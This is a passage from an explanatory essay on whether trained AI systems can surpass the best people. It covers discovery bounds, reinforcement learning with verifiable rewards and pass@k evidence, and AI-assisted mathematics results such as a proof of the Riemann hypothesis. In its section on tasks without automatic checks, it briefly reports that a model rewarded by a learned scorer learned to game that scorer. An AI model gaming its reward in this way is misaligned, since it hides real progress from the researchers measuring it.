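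Discoveries have to come from this unseen remainder, but so do most false statements. Uzunoglu and colleagues assume that there is a frontier of unseen statements, each with a probability between α and β of being true, given the training data. Beyond it lies a vast number of statements that are almost certainly false. Their theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

expected share of discoveries ≤ β × ( M + C + √( 3 ln(3/δ) / N ) ).

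Here M is the monofact rate, N is the number of training documents, and C is the calibration error, which measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the true frequencies. With 10,000 documents, a monofact rate of 20%, a calibration error of 5%, β = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.05 + 0.035), or about 14% of the statements the model generates. A similar lower bound applies if the model is well calibrated and keeps enough of its guesses at the frontier. The model must also make mistakes there. If frontier statements have a 10% chance of being true, it will produce nine false ones for every discovery.

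To test the theory, Uzunoglu and colleagues trained two open models to name a material from its chemical elements, desired properties and a partial description of its crystal structure. The test materials had entered a public database after the training data ended. The researchers varied the monofact rate, which is the share of training examples whose combination of elements occurred only once. Models trained at higher rates identified more new materials. The same happened when the models had to choose a change to a DNA sequence that would produce a given pattern of activity. More reasoning led to more discoveries at every monofact rate, but the trend remained. It disappeared when the models trained on the same materials data three or five times, apparently because they became less well calibrated.

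This is useful advice for assembling training data, but it doesn't show that training text limits the ideas a model can reach. The experiments counted rare combinations of elements, not facts that occur only once, and they varied only the last stages of training for models that had already processed an enormous amount of text. Every task also had a precise target, which Einstein didn't have.

The theorem limits how often a model's statements are discoveries, but it doesn't rule out any particular discovery. If only one statement in 1,000 is a discovery, but an automatic check can recognise it, then 5,000 independent attempts have an over 99% chance of finding at least one. The frontier also excludes anything whose truth the training data already settles. A mathematical theorem follows from its axioms however few people have thought of it, so the bound doesn't apply to a result like the counterexample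 to the Jacobian conjecture. A model trained by reinforcement learning to give correct answers instead of typical ones may also be so poorly calibrated, in this sense, that the limit becomes too loose to matter.

### What would a decisive test need?

A decisive test needs a much stronger historical model. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. A cutoff before 1907 would leave less text. The text would also have to go beyond English, since Einstein and many of the physicists he relied on wrote in German. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and logic problems might make up for some of the missing text, provided the problems don't contain modern ideas. The later training of talkie already used two modern Claude models, one as a judge and one as a conversation partner.

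An otherwise identical model trained on modern text should take the same test. Its training text includes many explanations of relativity, so if it can't produce the theory from the same prompts, the prompts or the model are too weak, and the historical model's failure is uninformative. The testers should also fix the number of attempts in advance and have the model choose its own final answer. Otherwise, people who know the right theory can easily pick one promising sentence out of thousands, as may have happened with Hla's pulses of light.

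Grading needs similar care, because an empty theory can pass a reasonable-looking test. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) examined a common test for simplified models of physical systems, which is whether they correctly predict their own future state. A model that represents every state as zero passed for 124 of 129 chaotic systems, although it contained no information about any of them. It failed every time on a second test, which checked whether the simplified model preserved measurable quantities. For general relativity, graders could ask a language model how far the Sun bends starlight. Einstein's 1911 calculation gave half the value that the finished theory gives, so the answer would show whether the language model had gone beyond what he had already published.

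One historical discovery would not be enough, since a model could succeed because of a single leaked page or fail through bad luck. Testers could add recent discoveries made after the cutoff of an ordinary frontier model, as Uzunoglu and colleagues did with materials. This lets them test models at full strength, but few recent discoveries changed their field as relativity did. Open problems avoid leaks altogether because no text contains the answer, but a failure is hard to interpret when nobody knows whether a solution is within reach.

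## Does reinforcement learning take a model past its pretraining?

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Its neural networks had first learned to predict moves from human games, and then improved by playing against earlier versions of themselves. In 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which began with random play and used no human games. After three days of training it beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to none. Its successor, AlphaZero, used the same method for chess, shogi and Go, and beat the strongest programs in all three.

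AlphaGo Zero learned from its own searches. To choose a move, it looked ahead through many possible continuations, using the network to decide which to examine and to estimate who would win. This usually found a better move than the network's first suggestion. Gradient descent then trained the network to predict the moves the search had favored and the winner of the game, and the improved network made the next searches stronger. The rules of Go determined the winner, and they don't depend on how well anyone plays. A network trained by gradient descent can therefore surpass every human player when a game supplies the reward.

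Reinforcement learning is harder for language models than for programs that learn games through self-play. In self-play, one side wins every game and the opponent is always about as strong as the player, so even a beginner's games show which moves worked better. The difficulty of a mathematics problem doesn't adjust to the model, so a weak model may fail a hard problem every time and have no success to learn from.

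Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out two more differences between Go and language. A Go player has at most 361 points to choose from, while a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, often thousands of times in one answer. Language training also has to start from a pretrained model, because random tokens make gibberish, whereas random moves still make a game of Go. What the model learned in pretraining then guides which answers it generates. Most answers that depart from this are nonsense and get no reward, which may keep training close to what the model could already write.

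### How an attempt becomes a lesson

RLVR needs a collection of problems and a program that checks the answers. In a common version of the method, the model writes a group of attempts at one problem, say 16, each with its own chain of thought. The checker gives an attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training program then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

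advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If four of the 16 attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one −0.58. Gradient descent makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to these numbers.

When all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the problem doesn't change the weights. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, note that the problems a model most needs to learn from are therefore the ones that teach it least. If the model solves a problem once in a million attempts, the chance that a group of 16 earns any reward is

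1 − (1 − 0.000001)^16 ≈ 0.000016,

or about one group in 62,500. Gradient descent lacked a usable signal for hidden parity too, but there the network at least saw the right answers. Here it sees only its own failures.

### What pass@k measures

Researchers who want to know whether RLVR adds ability usually compare models by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

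pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k,

and the score on a whole test is the average over its problems.

| Success rate per attempt | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 15% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 23% |
| One in a million | 0.0016% | 0.026% |

Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers collect n attempts, count the c correct ones and calculate how often a random selection of k attempts would include none of them. The estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C denotes a binomial coefficient. With two correct answers in ten attempts, 56 of the 120 possible sets of three contain no correct answer, so the estimated pass@3 is 53%.

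A high pass@k shows that a model can reach solutions that a single attempt would usually miss. No particular k marks the boundary of what a model can do, though many researchers treat pass@k at a large k as that boundary. As Yue and colleagues acknowledge, even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution. Repeated failure doesn't prove that a problem is beyond a model either, since a model that fails 128 times in a row could still have a success rate of about 2%.

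Lucky guesses are another problem. Answers in the AIME, an American school mathematics contest, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program guessing at random would solve about 23% of the problems within 256 attempts and 64% within 1,024. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems that their models solved. The original model produced at least one valid solution in five of the six clear cases, and the model trained by RLVR did so in four of six. Guessing matters much less in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests.

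### Base models catch up

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics, programming and questions about pictures. The mathematics models came from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families and had between 7 and 32 billion weights. The RLVR models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and mathematics problems, the original 32-billion-weight model was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

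The table follows one 7-billion-weight model during training on competition problems.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Another RLVR model solved 19 of the 30 AIME problems from 2024, while its base model solved the same 19 and four others. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model's ability limits what current RLVR can achieve. Training on solutions from a stronger model, however, raised scores at every number of attempts, k.

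Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@256. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 20% of attempts and another in 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.1%. The average pass@1 rises from 11% to 45%, but the average pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 61% because the model now rarely solves the second problem.

In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 published models with their starting models to look for new ability. Yang divided the gains on physics and mathematics problems into three parts. A model may finish more often before it runs out of tokens, be right more often when it finishes, or solve problems that its starting model finished and got wrong in all eight attempts. With tight token limits, finishing more often accounted for 82% of the change. Newly solved problems, minus those lost in the same way, added at most 2.1 percentage points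 on any of the four test sets.

Yang also checked 144 cases in which only the RLVR model had solved a physics problem, and just five held up as real gains in physics. Yang then used a language model to look for the step that made the RLVR model's solution succeed. In all 26 cases with a decisive step, the starting model had written that step in another attempt. However, Yang's starting models had already learned to write long chains of reasoning. Physics also made up at most about 1% of the training problems for nearly all the models whose developers stated the mix. The checks therefore tested whether RLVR on mathematics had created new ability in physics as much as they tested RLVR itself.

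### Problems that training unlocked

Other trained models stayed ahead of their base models even when both were allowed many attempts. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) trained a 24-billion-weight Mistral model, which stayed between 13 and 30 points ahead of its base model on contest mathematics at every number of attempts up to 128. In *AuXSpec* (2026), a model learned to write formal statements of what a program should do. After RLVR, it solved 96.3% of the test problems within 256 attempts, compared with 85.7% for its starting model. It solved 33 problems that the starting model couldn't, and failed on only one that the starting model had solved.

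Training for longer might also help. The best-known example is ProRL, which prolongs reinforcement learning well beyond the usual length. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that ProRL expanded what a model could solve on tasks where the base model did badly, such as puzzles made of letters on a grid. Yang tested a later version, trained for 3,000 steps. At the token limit used in training, this model's gain in physics came entirely from finishing its answers more often. Yet it produced two of Yang's five verified new solutions, and its total would be higher if Yang also counted problems that the starting model never solved but sometimes left unfinished.

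The clearest case of a new skill comes from an experiment by Sun and colleagues. They turned an old computer game, Manufactoria, into a set of programming problems in a made-up language. In one group of problems, the model had to build a small machine that accepts a tape only if it contains a given sequence of colors. A model with 4 billion weights failed all 12,800 attempts, 128 on each of 100 test problems, so its average success rate was probably below 0.023%.

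Ordinary pass/fail training achieved nothing, as expected with zero advantages. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed. This stopped helping after about 100 steps, when complete solutions were still extremely rare but now common enough for pass/fail training to find one occasionally. After they switched back to pass/fail rewards, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose sharply to nearly 100%. The trained model solved the whole test set. Before this training, the model produced no solutions in any practical number of attempts, so it's hard to describe the improvement as merely choosing better among solutions it was already producing.

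Cai and colleagues used a teacher instead of partial credit. In each of three rounds, they gave the model 256 attempts at every training problem to find those just within or just beyond its reach. A stronger model wrote solutions to 20 of these, and the weaker model learned from them before RLVR on problems of suitable difficulty. Across five models, pass@256 on three mathematics tests rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The number of unsolved problems, summed over the five models, fell from 538 to 350, as the models solved 226 they had previously failed and failed 38 they had previously solved.

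Some of that gain comes from the teacher, and researchers already knew that copying a stronger model adds ability. One of the starting models also had a pass@1 of zero on AIME 2024, which is suspiciously low for a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Its answers may often have been cut off or badly formatted, and if so, some of the improvement is what Yang would call finishing.

### How small improvements multiply

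A model can become able to solve a long problem without learning any new step. Suppose a problem has three steps, and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. If the steps are independent, it gets all three right in

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%

of attempts. If training raises each step to 90%, the figure becomes 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%. Training on the single steps is also much easier. A group of 16 attempts at a step with a 10% success rate contains a success 81% of the time, whereas a group of attempts at the full problem contains one only 1.6% of the time.

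Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* with four invented kinds of algebra. In one of them, the model combines groups of three letters by adding their positions in the alphabet, counting A as 0 and starting again at A after Z, so that A,C,Z and B,B,C give B,D,B. The models trained only on single operations and were then tested on chains of two to five. Of the test problems that a model had never solved in 128 attempts before this training, 22.6% reached a success rate of at least 12.5%, with an average of about 60%. The success rate on a chain closely followed the product of the success rates on its steps.

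Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on how the term is defined. RLVR improved skills the models already had, which let them solve problems they couldn't solve before. But some Llama and Gemma models got worse at single operations they had previously done well, because RLVR rewards average performance and doesn't preserve each skill.

Models don't always learn to combine skills this easily. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained by reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills often solved more than 69% of the problems that used one skill, but mostly failed on problems that combined two. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that training on chains of three to five subproblems helped if the model had first seen examples of two-part chains. Without those examples, the training didn't help, even though the model could solve the parts.

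The results may differ because multiplying the success rates of the steps gives the success rate of the whole chain only if the model attempts the chain. Wang and colleagues used general-purpose models, whose pretraining text probably included many multi-step calculations, and the expressions in their tasks showed which operations to perform. A model that has never chained two steps may produce almost no successes for reinforcement learning to reward. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) therefore recommends training on composed tasks, which also improved the individual skills in its experiments.

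Once a model can combine steps, it may combine them in new ways. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers arithmetically to reach a target, as in 3 × 7 + 5 = 26. After reinforcement learning, models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on and found expressions with unfamiliar structures. They learned expressions that split the work evenly before they learned long, lopsided chains, some of which stayed difficult.

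### A few decisions the base model would not make

A small share of the tokens can account for the difference between a base model and its RLVR version. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave both versions of a 4-billion-weight model the same partial answer at every step. The program used the RLVR model's choice where the two versions' most likely next tokens differed, and sampled from the base model everywhere else.

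When the RLVR model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, pass@1 on 120 AIME problems rose from the base model's 10.0% to 18.4%, which is 90.5% of the way to the RLVR model's 19.3%. Making the base model start with "Alright", the RLVR model's usual first word, achieved 35% of the gain.

Most of the benefit came from later choices. In one solution, the base model had added 404 and 405 and was about to move on, but the RLVR model inserted "Wait" and the text then checked for double-counting. A fixed rule that forced the base model to write "Wait" at likely places lowered its score to 4.5%. The skill evidently lies in choosing when to stop and check, or in the many less noticeable wording changes that made up most of the borrowed tokens.

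These findings fit the way probabilities multiply. If a solution depends on ten such choices and the base model makes each of them 20% of the time, it will make all ten only about once in ten million attempts. The odds must be better than that on most of these AIME problems, because the base model caught up with the RLVR model at 256 attempts, with both solving about 61%. The combined method solved 67.5%, a statistically clear lead over the RLVR model but a less certain one over the base model. So the training had taught useful choices, but it had also made the RLVR model's answers so similar that it missed some solutions those choices allowed.

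### Why the studies disagree

How often the starting model succeeds explains much of the disagreement.

| Study | Task | Training | Problems solved within k attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | Contest mathematics | Ordinary RLVR | From 69% to 64% (k = 256) |
| Zhang, Lu and colleagues | AIME | Ordinary RLVR | From 61.6% to 61.4% (k = 256) |
| *AuXSpec* | Program specifications | RLVR after training on examples | From 86% to 96% (k = 256) |
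| Cai and colleagues | Contest mathematics | Teacher's solutions and RLVR, in rounds | Up 9.8 points on average (k = 256) |
| Sun and colleagues | Puzzles in an invented language | Partial credit, then pass/fail | From 0% to 100% (k = 128) |

Mathematics contests are well represented on the web, and the first two base models could already solve most of the problems given enough attempts, so RLVR had many successes to make more frequent and little pressure to find new ones. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) similarly found that, in school mathematics, the base model could solve all 29 problems that training had apparently fixed when it was given 64 attempts at each. The invented puzzles left far more to learn, and partial credit let training start.

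The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the model's earlier training. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning applied directly to a partly pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on school mathematics. After the same model had learned from worked solutions, reinforcement learning mainly made it more reliable on problems it could already solve.

The length of training has no such consistent effect. Yue and colleagues' model lost coverage as training went on, and among the models that Yang compared, the number of training steps was almost unrelated to how many new problems they solved. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes two phases in the RLVR training of a base model with a trillion weights. The model first became able to solve a wider range of problems, and then, over a much longer phase, became more reliable within that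 range. Extra steps seem to expand a model's ability only while it is still finding new kinds of solution.

Even if RLVR couldn't take a model past its base model's pass@256, the model wouldn't be limited to human level. If a base model solves a problem once in 200 attempts and the best people can't solve it at all, RLVR could raise the model's success rate to one in two. That would be superhuman, even if every step were one the base model had already written. The limit may also move, because the trained model becomes the starting point for the next round. A model with a one-in-a-million chance of solving a problem today could have a one-in-a-hundred chance after practicing on easier ones, and ordinary RLVR can then raise the rate further.

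### When there is nothing to reward

If a problem gives no partial credit, has no easier related problems to learn from, and has never been solved by a teacher, the model can only keep attempting it. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success and uses 10,000 tokens, the first success would take about 10 billion tokens on average. A large developer could afford that for one important problem, but hardly for a training set of thousands. If the chance were one in a trillion, no developer could afford it even for one problem.

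Partial credit helps even when success isn't so rare. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), a small model learned to answer questions with a search tool. Giving credit for partly correct answers worked better than rewarding only exact ones, even when the test counted only exact answers.

New strategies are especially hard to reward because familiar ones often earn some reward already. In *OMEGA*, accuracy stayed near zero in most tests that required a different approach from the one the model had practiced. Sun and colleagues found a similar weakness in models that wrote programs to simulate bouncing balls. The models did fairly well with tighter boxes and new combinations of moving parts, but much less well with special starting positions that make a ball repeat the same path forever.

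Many valuable tasks have no automatic check. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, gives open-ended helpfulness as an example. Developers can train a second model to score such answers, but the scorer only approximates what people want, and training tends to exploit its mistakes. When Yang tried to reward a model for describing the physics of a problem correctly, the model learned to game the scorer, and Yang could no longer measure whether its physics had improved.

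Sometimes a reliable check exists but takes too long. A computer can test a proposed counterexample to a conjecture in seconds, so a model can make thousands of attempts in a day. But astronomers had to wait for the solar eclipse of 1919 to test general relativity's prediction of how much the Sun bends starlight.

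## What have trained systems done beyond the best people?

In 2026, trained models went further beyond people in mathematics than in any subject where computers can't quickly check the results. A computer can check a proof far faster than anyone can test a theory of gravity. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was an early case, and by the end of November models had helped settle questions that mathematicians had worked on for more than a century.

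### From ten problems to four thousand

At the start of August, OpenAI announced results on ten problems in fields ranging from high-dimensional geometry to cryptography. An internal version of its model Astra had found the arguments, and OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* put the token cost at about $2,000. As the software developer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out, the company didn't say how many other problems it had spent money on without solving them, so nobody could work out a success rate.

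OpenAI began training another internal model on 28 August. By 21 September the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. It had also solved a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. That problem was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars, and people had solved only one of them before. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported that rumors about the proof's origins circulated among mathematicians and that OpenAI denied all the allegations.

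In its next release, on 6 October, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 problems. It had posed about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI estimates in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, convert this very roughly into 1 to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000. They also report the shares that OpenAI considers fully or partly solved, from which the numbers in the table are calculated.

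| Outcome | Problems (approximate) | Share of the 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Full solution | 234 | 5.9% |
| Solution of special cases | 100 | 2.5% |
| Other progress | 37 | 0.9% |
| No published progress | 3,628 | 90.7% |

Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three papers and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics. About 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. By Leech and colleagues' count, the release covers 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, though AI models ranked the problems.

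One of the results settles a question that goes back to David Hilbert, which is whether a general method exists for deciding if a polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no method works for every equation if the solutions have to be whole numbers. The version for fractions stayed open because the natural approach required a certain kind of formula that picks out the whole numbers among the fractions, and nobody could find one. The model's 62-page proof, which relies on two other results in the release, does not use such a formula.

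Another result concerns the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal such as a recorded sound into its frequencies. For a signal of n numbers, the direct method takes about n² steps. The fast method that programmers have used since the 1960s takes about n log n, or 20 million steps instead of a trillion for a million numbers. OpenAI's October algorithm takes about

n × (log n)^0.9999999999999

steps. For a billion numbers, if both methods had the same overheads, it would save one step in about three trillion. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, doesn't expect anyone to use it soon. Its interest is that n log n is not the minimum.

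### What was new in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, who had posted the Jacobian counterexample in July, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …,

which mathematicians extend to complex numbers s for which the sum itself has no finite value. The same function is also a product with one factor for each prime number, so it contains complete information about where the primes lie. Apart from some well-understood zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, every zero of the function has a real part between 0 and 1. The hypothesis is that the real part is always exactly 1/2.

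Each zero adds a wave to the number of primes up to x. If the zero has real part β, its wave grows roughly like x^β, so zeros further to the right would make the primes less regular. There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴. One of OpenAI's October papers had excluded zeros with a real part above 7/8, which limits the error in the predicted number of primes to about 10²¹, or about 5% of the total. If every zero has real part 1/2, the limit falls to about 10¹², or one prime in 18 billion. Both limits leave out some slowly growing factors. Before October, nobody had excluded even a narrow strip of fixed width. The number theorist Frank Calegari, quoted by Leech and colleagues, said no one had imagined proving such a strong partial result without also proving the whole hypothesis.

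Alpöge and Claude's proof does not count primes directly. It uses sums like

G(y) = Σ Λ(n) (y/n − 1) − y ln y + (1 + γ) y,

where n runs over the whole numbers up to y. Λ(n) is ln p if n is a power of a prime p and zero otherwise, and γ is a constant, about 0.577. The last two terms remove the smooth trend, and G shows how the primes fluctuate around it. For y = 10, the numbers 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9 contribute, and their terms add up to 9.11. The trend is 7.25, so G is 1.86. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, G(y) always stays within about 0.046 × √y of ln 2π, which is 1.84. For y = 10 that allows a difference of 0.15, and the actual difference is 0.02.

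*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides the argument into one hard estimate and two familiar deductions from it. The estimate is that a combination of sums like G never rises much above √x for x between Y and Y^1.5, where Y can be arbitrarily large.

A zero to the right of the line would eventually push the sum above this ceiling. If a zero had real part 0.6, its wave at y = 10¹⁰⁰ would be 10⁶⁰ high, to within a constant factor, while the ceiling might be at 10⁵¹. The wave's crests are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so the stretch from Y to Y^1.5 contains more of them as Y grows. For large enough Y, the sum would therefore exceed the ceiling somewhere in that stretch. The waves of different zeros might partly cancel, and the proof uses complex analysis to deal with that. Zeros to the left of the line are then ruled out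 too, because zeros come in mirror pairs, and one with real part 0.4 would need a partner with real part 0.6.

The new ideas are in the estimate. An analogous statement for finite number systems has been a theorem since the 1940s, and the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov later found a more elementary proof of some cases. To show that an equation has few solutions, he constructed a polynomial that is zero several times at every solution, just as (x − 3)² is zero twice at x = 3. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a tenfold zero at each solution, there are at most 100 solutions.

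The obstacle to carrying Stepanov's method over to the primes was that finding repeated zeros involves taking derivatives, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. The new proof replaces the repetitions with operations called theta lifts, each of which turns one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the numbers up to x, the proof chains together about √x of these lifts, or about 1,000 when x is a million.

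### How much of it was Claude's?

Alpöge says Claude suggested the length of that chain. He had combined two ideas in a simplified setting and steered the work towards a case that resembled it, but he writes that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He also says he has little mastery of one of the theories the proof relies on. Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, so he has an interest in praising it, but crediting Claude with an idea also means giving up credit for it himself.

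In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage (2026), writes that Alpöge is perhaps better than anyone at getting new theorems out of AI. He doesn't know how much of this is due to skill and how much to better models and more computing power, but he guesses that both matter.

Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes an earlier attempt with almost no expert help. A staff member asked an unreleased version of Claude to try the Riemann hypothesis, and people then did little more than tell it to keep going and to "believe in itself". According to Scientific American, Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work and used 60 more copies of itself to vet them. It didn't prove the hypothesis, but it raised the share of zeros known to lie on the critical line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%.

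The mathematician James Maynard said at the time that none of those approaches offered a path to the full hypothesis. The proof that came about three months later used a different approach. By then the guidance had changed completely and the model may also have improved, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The October results are better evidence of what a model can do by itself, since most needed only one prompt. But the result closest to the Riemann hypothesis, a partial result about zeros above 7/8, did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it needed much more than three hours.

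The Alpöge/Claude proof of the Riemann hypothesis is correct, although almost all of the proofs people announce each year are wrong (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean, and a day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two of the programs they used have themselves been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein ran a separate check on his university's computers. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that a second, independently written checker also found no errors.

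A 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by a human, Alessandro Masullo, appeared on the same day. Readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within hours, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

### What this means for a human ceiling

In mathematics, it is no longer tenable to claim that trained systems cannot exceed the best individual people. No one had proved the Riemann hypothesis in 167 years, even as the tools available to mathematicians improved. Even if Alpöge supplied half of the ideas in the proof, some of the others were ideas that no mathematician had found.

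The achievement doesn't meet the Google DeepMind report's stricter standard for superintelligence, which compares a system with at least 100,000 years of expert work on one problem. About 600 mathematicians would have had to work full-time on the Riemann hypothesis since 1859 to reach that total.

Fast search explains the later results less well than it explains the Jacobian counterexample, which a sceptic could attribute to trying many polynomials until one worked. Only 78 of the 372 October results are counterexamples. Most of the others prove or disprove general statements, and for a statement like the Riemann hypothesis there is no list of candidate proofs for a program to run through.

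A better reply is that the models mainly combine what people already know. The paper on zeros above 7/8 describes its contribution as a way of making two existing methods compatible. Torres cites a Quanta Magazine report in which the number theorist Filippo Nuccio says the argument for the full hypothesis draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Almost nobody has mastered all of that, but a model can read everything mathematicians have published about it. So the models may have surpassed people partly through breadth, much as the model in the ten-subject exam had a higher average score than every specialist. That would still put them above human level on these problems, and it would explain why they can settle old questions in number theory but haven't shown that they could invent general relativity.

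We can learn little from these results about what text prediction can achieve without further training. The systems reason for millions of tokens before they answer, and developers of such models normally use reinforcement learning to make that reasoning more effective. The August attempt also relied on dozens of cooperating copies, and the November proof relied on a mathematician. OpenAI could test how much pretraining contributed by giving the version of its model from before reinforcement learning the same 4,000 problems and the same number of tokens. If that version solved even a few, the base model would already have had abilities beyond those of the people it learned from. If it solved none, more of the success would be due to reinforcement learning or something else in the later training.

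### Where the models fell short

The October model produced no published result on about nine problems in ten. This is a poor measure of its limits, because three hours is very little time for an open problem, and a problem that hasn't been solved yet may still be solved later. It also doesn't show that the model is below human level, since people hadn't solved these problems either. The failures would be more informative if outsiders could study them, but OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the results. The success rate also depends on who chooses the problems. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier announcement had put it at 45%.

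Whether a computer can check the answer probably matters more. Training can reward a correct proof automatically, and a model that works with Lean gets immediate feedback on which step is wrong. Cryptography is similar, because an attack on a cipher either works or doesn't. Willison mentions that in July, Anthropic used its model Claude Mythos Preview to find cryptographic weaknesses, at a cost of $100,000 in tokens.

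Models have no comparable lead over the best people on questions that only an experiment or future events can answer, as the Metaculus forecasts and the SciPredict questions showed. The lack of automatic checks may not be the only reason, because such questions also depend on facts that reasoning cannot supply. For example, a mathematician or a model can in principle settle a question about primes by reasoning alone, but neither can work out next year's election result that way.

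Some failures have more to do with how people use a model than with how hard the task is. For example, GPT-5 had trouble with long rows of bits when its reasoning was switched off. Citing this as evidence that models count worse than humans would be misleading, like judging a child's counting after allowing only a glance at the row.

### Solving and understanding

Mathematicians usually want a proof to explain why a statement is true, and Alpöge's release doesn't yet give anyone that explanation. The written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, so he published only the code. Torres reports that Terence Tao places the result at the far end of a range from proofs people can read to proofs that exist only in Lean.

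Rubinstein used Claude, Codex and Gemini to write a guide to the proof for human readers, and had 265 pages two days after the announcement. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from thirteen other statements but proves none of them outright. It is a working draft, and few people could have written as much about an unfamiliar proof in two days. It is therefore weak evidence that models explain less well than they prove, but models have no result in exposition comparable to their results in proof.

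Calegari tells his students that the goal of mathematics is understanding, not a race to prove something first by pressing buttons. Aaronson gives a practical reason to seek understanding. He has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in all 372 October results could use them to do new things, some of them useful. He adds that we could also leave the understanding and the applications to AI, if we were happy to.

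If the goal of mathematics is understanding, the autumn's results cover only part of what the best mathematicians do. They also decide which questions are worth asking and develop concepts that make hard questions easier. People posed all the famous problems the models solved. A proof checker can verify whether an argument is valid, but not whether a definition is fruitful or an explanation is clear, so reinforcement learning has no equally reliable reward for good definitions or clear explanations.

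## Do accumulating errors and fixed weights limit what a model can do?

Models used millions of tokens of reasoning to produce the proofs of autumn 2026. An argument by Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, implies that a GPT-style network should almost never reason for that long without going wrong.

On a slide for a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) used e for the probability that any one token takes a text outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

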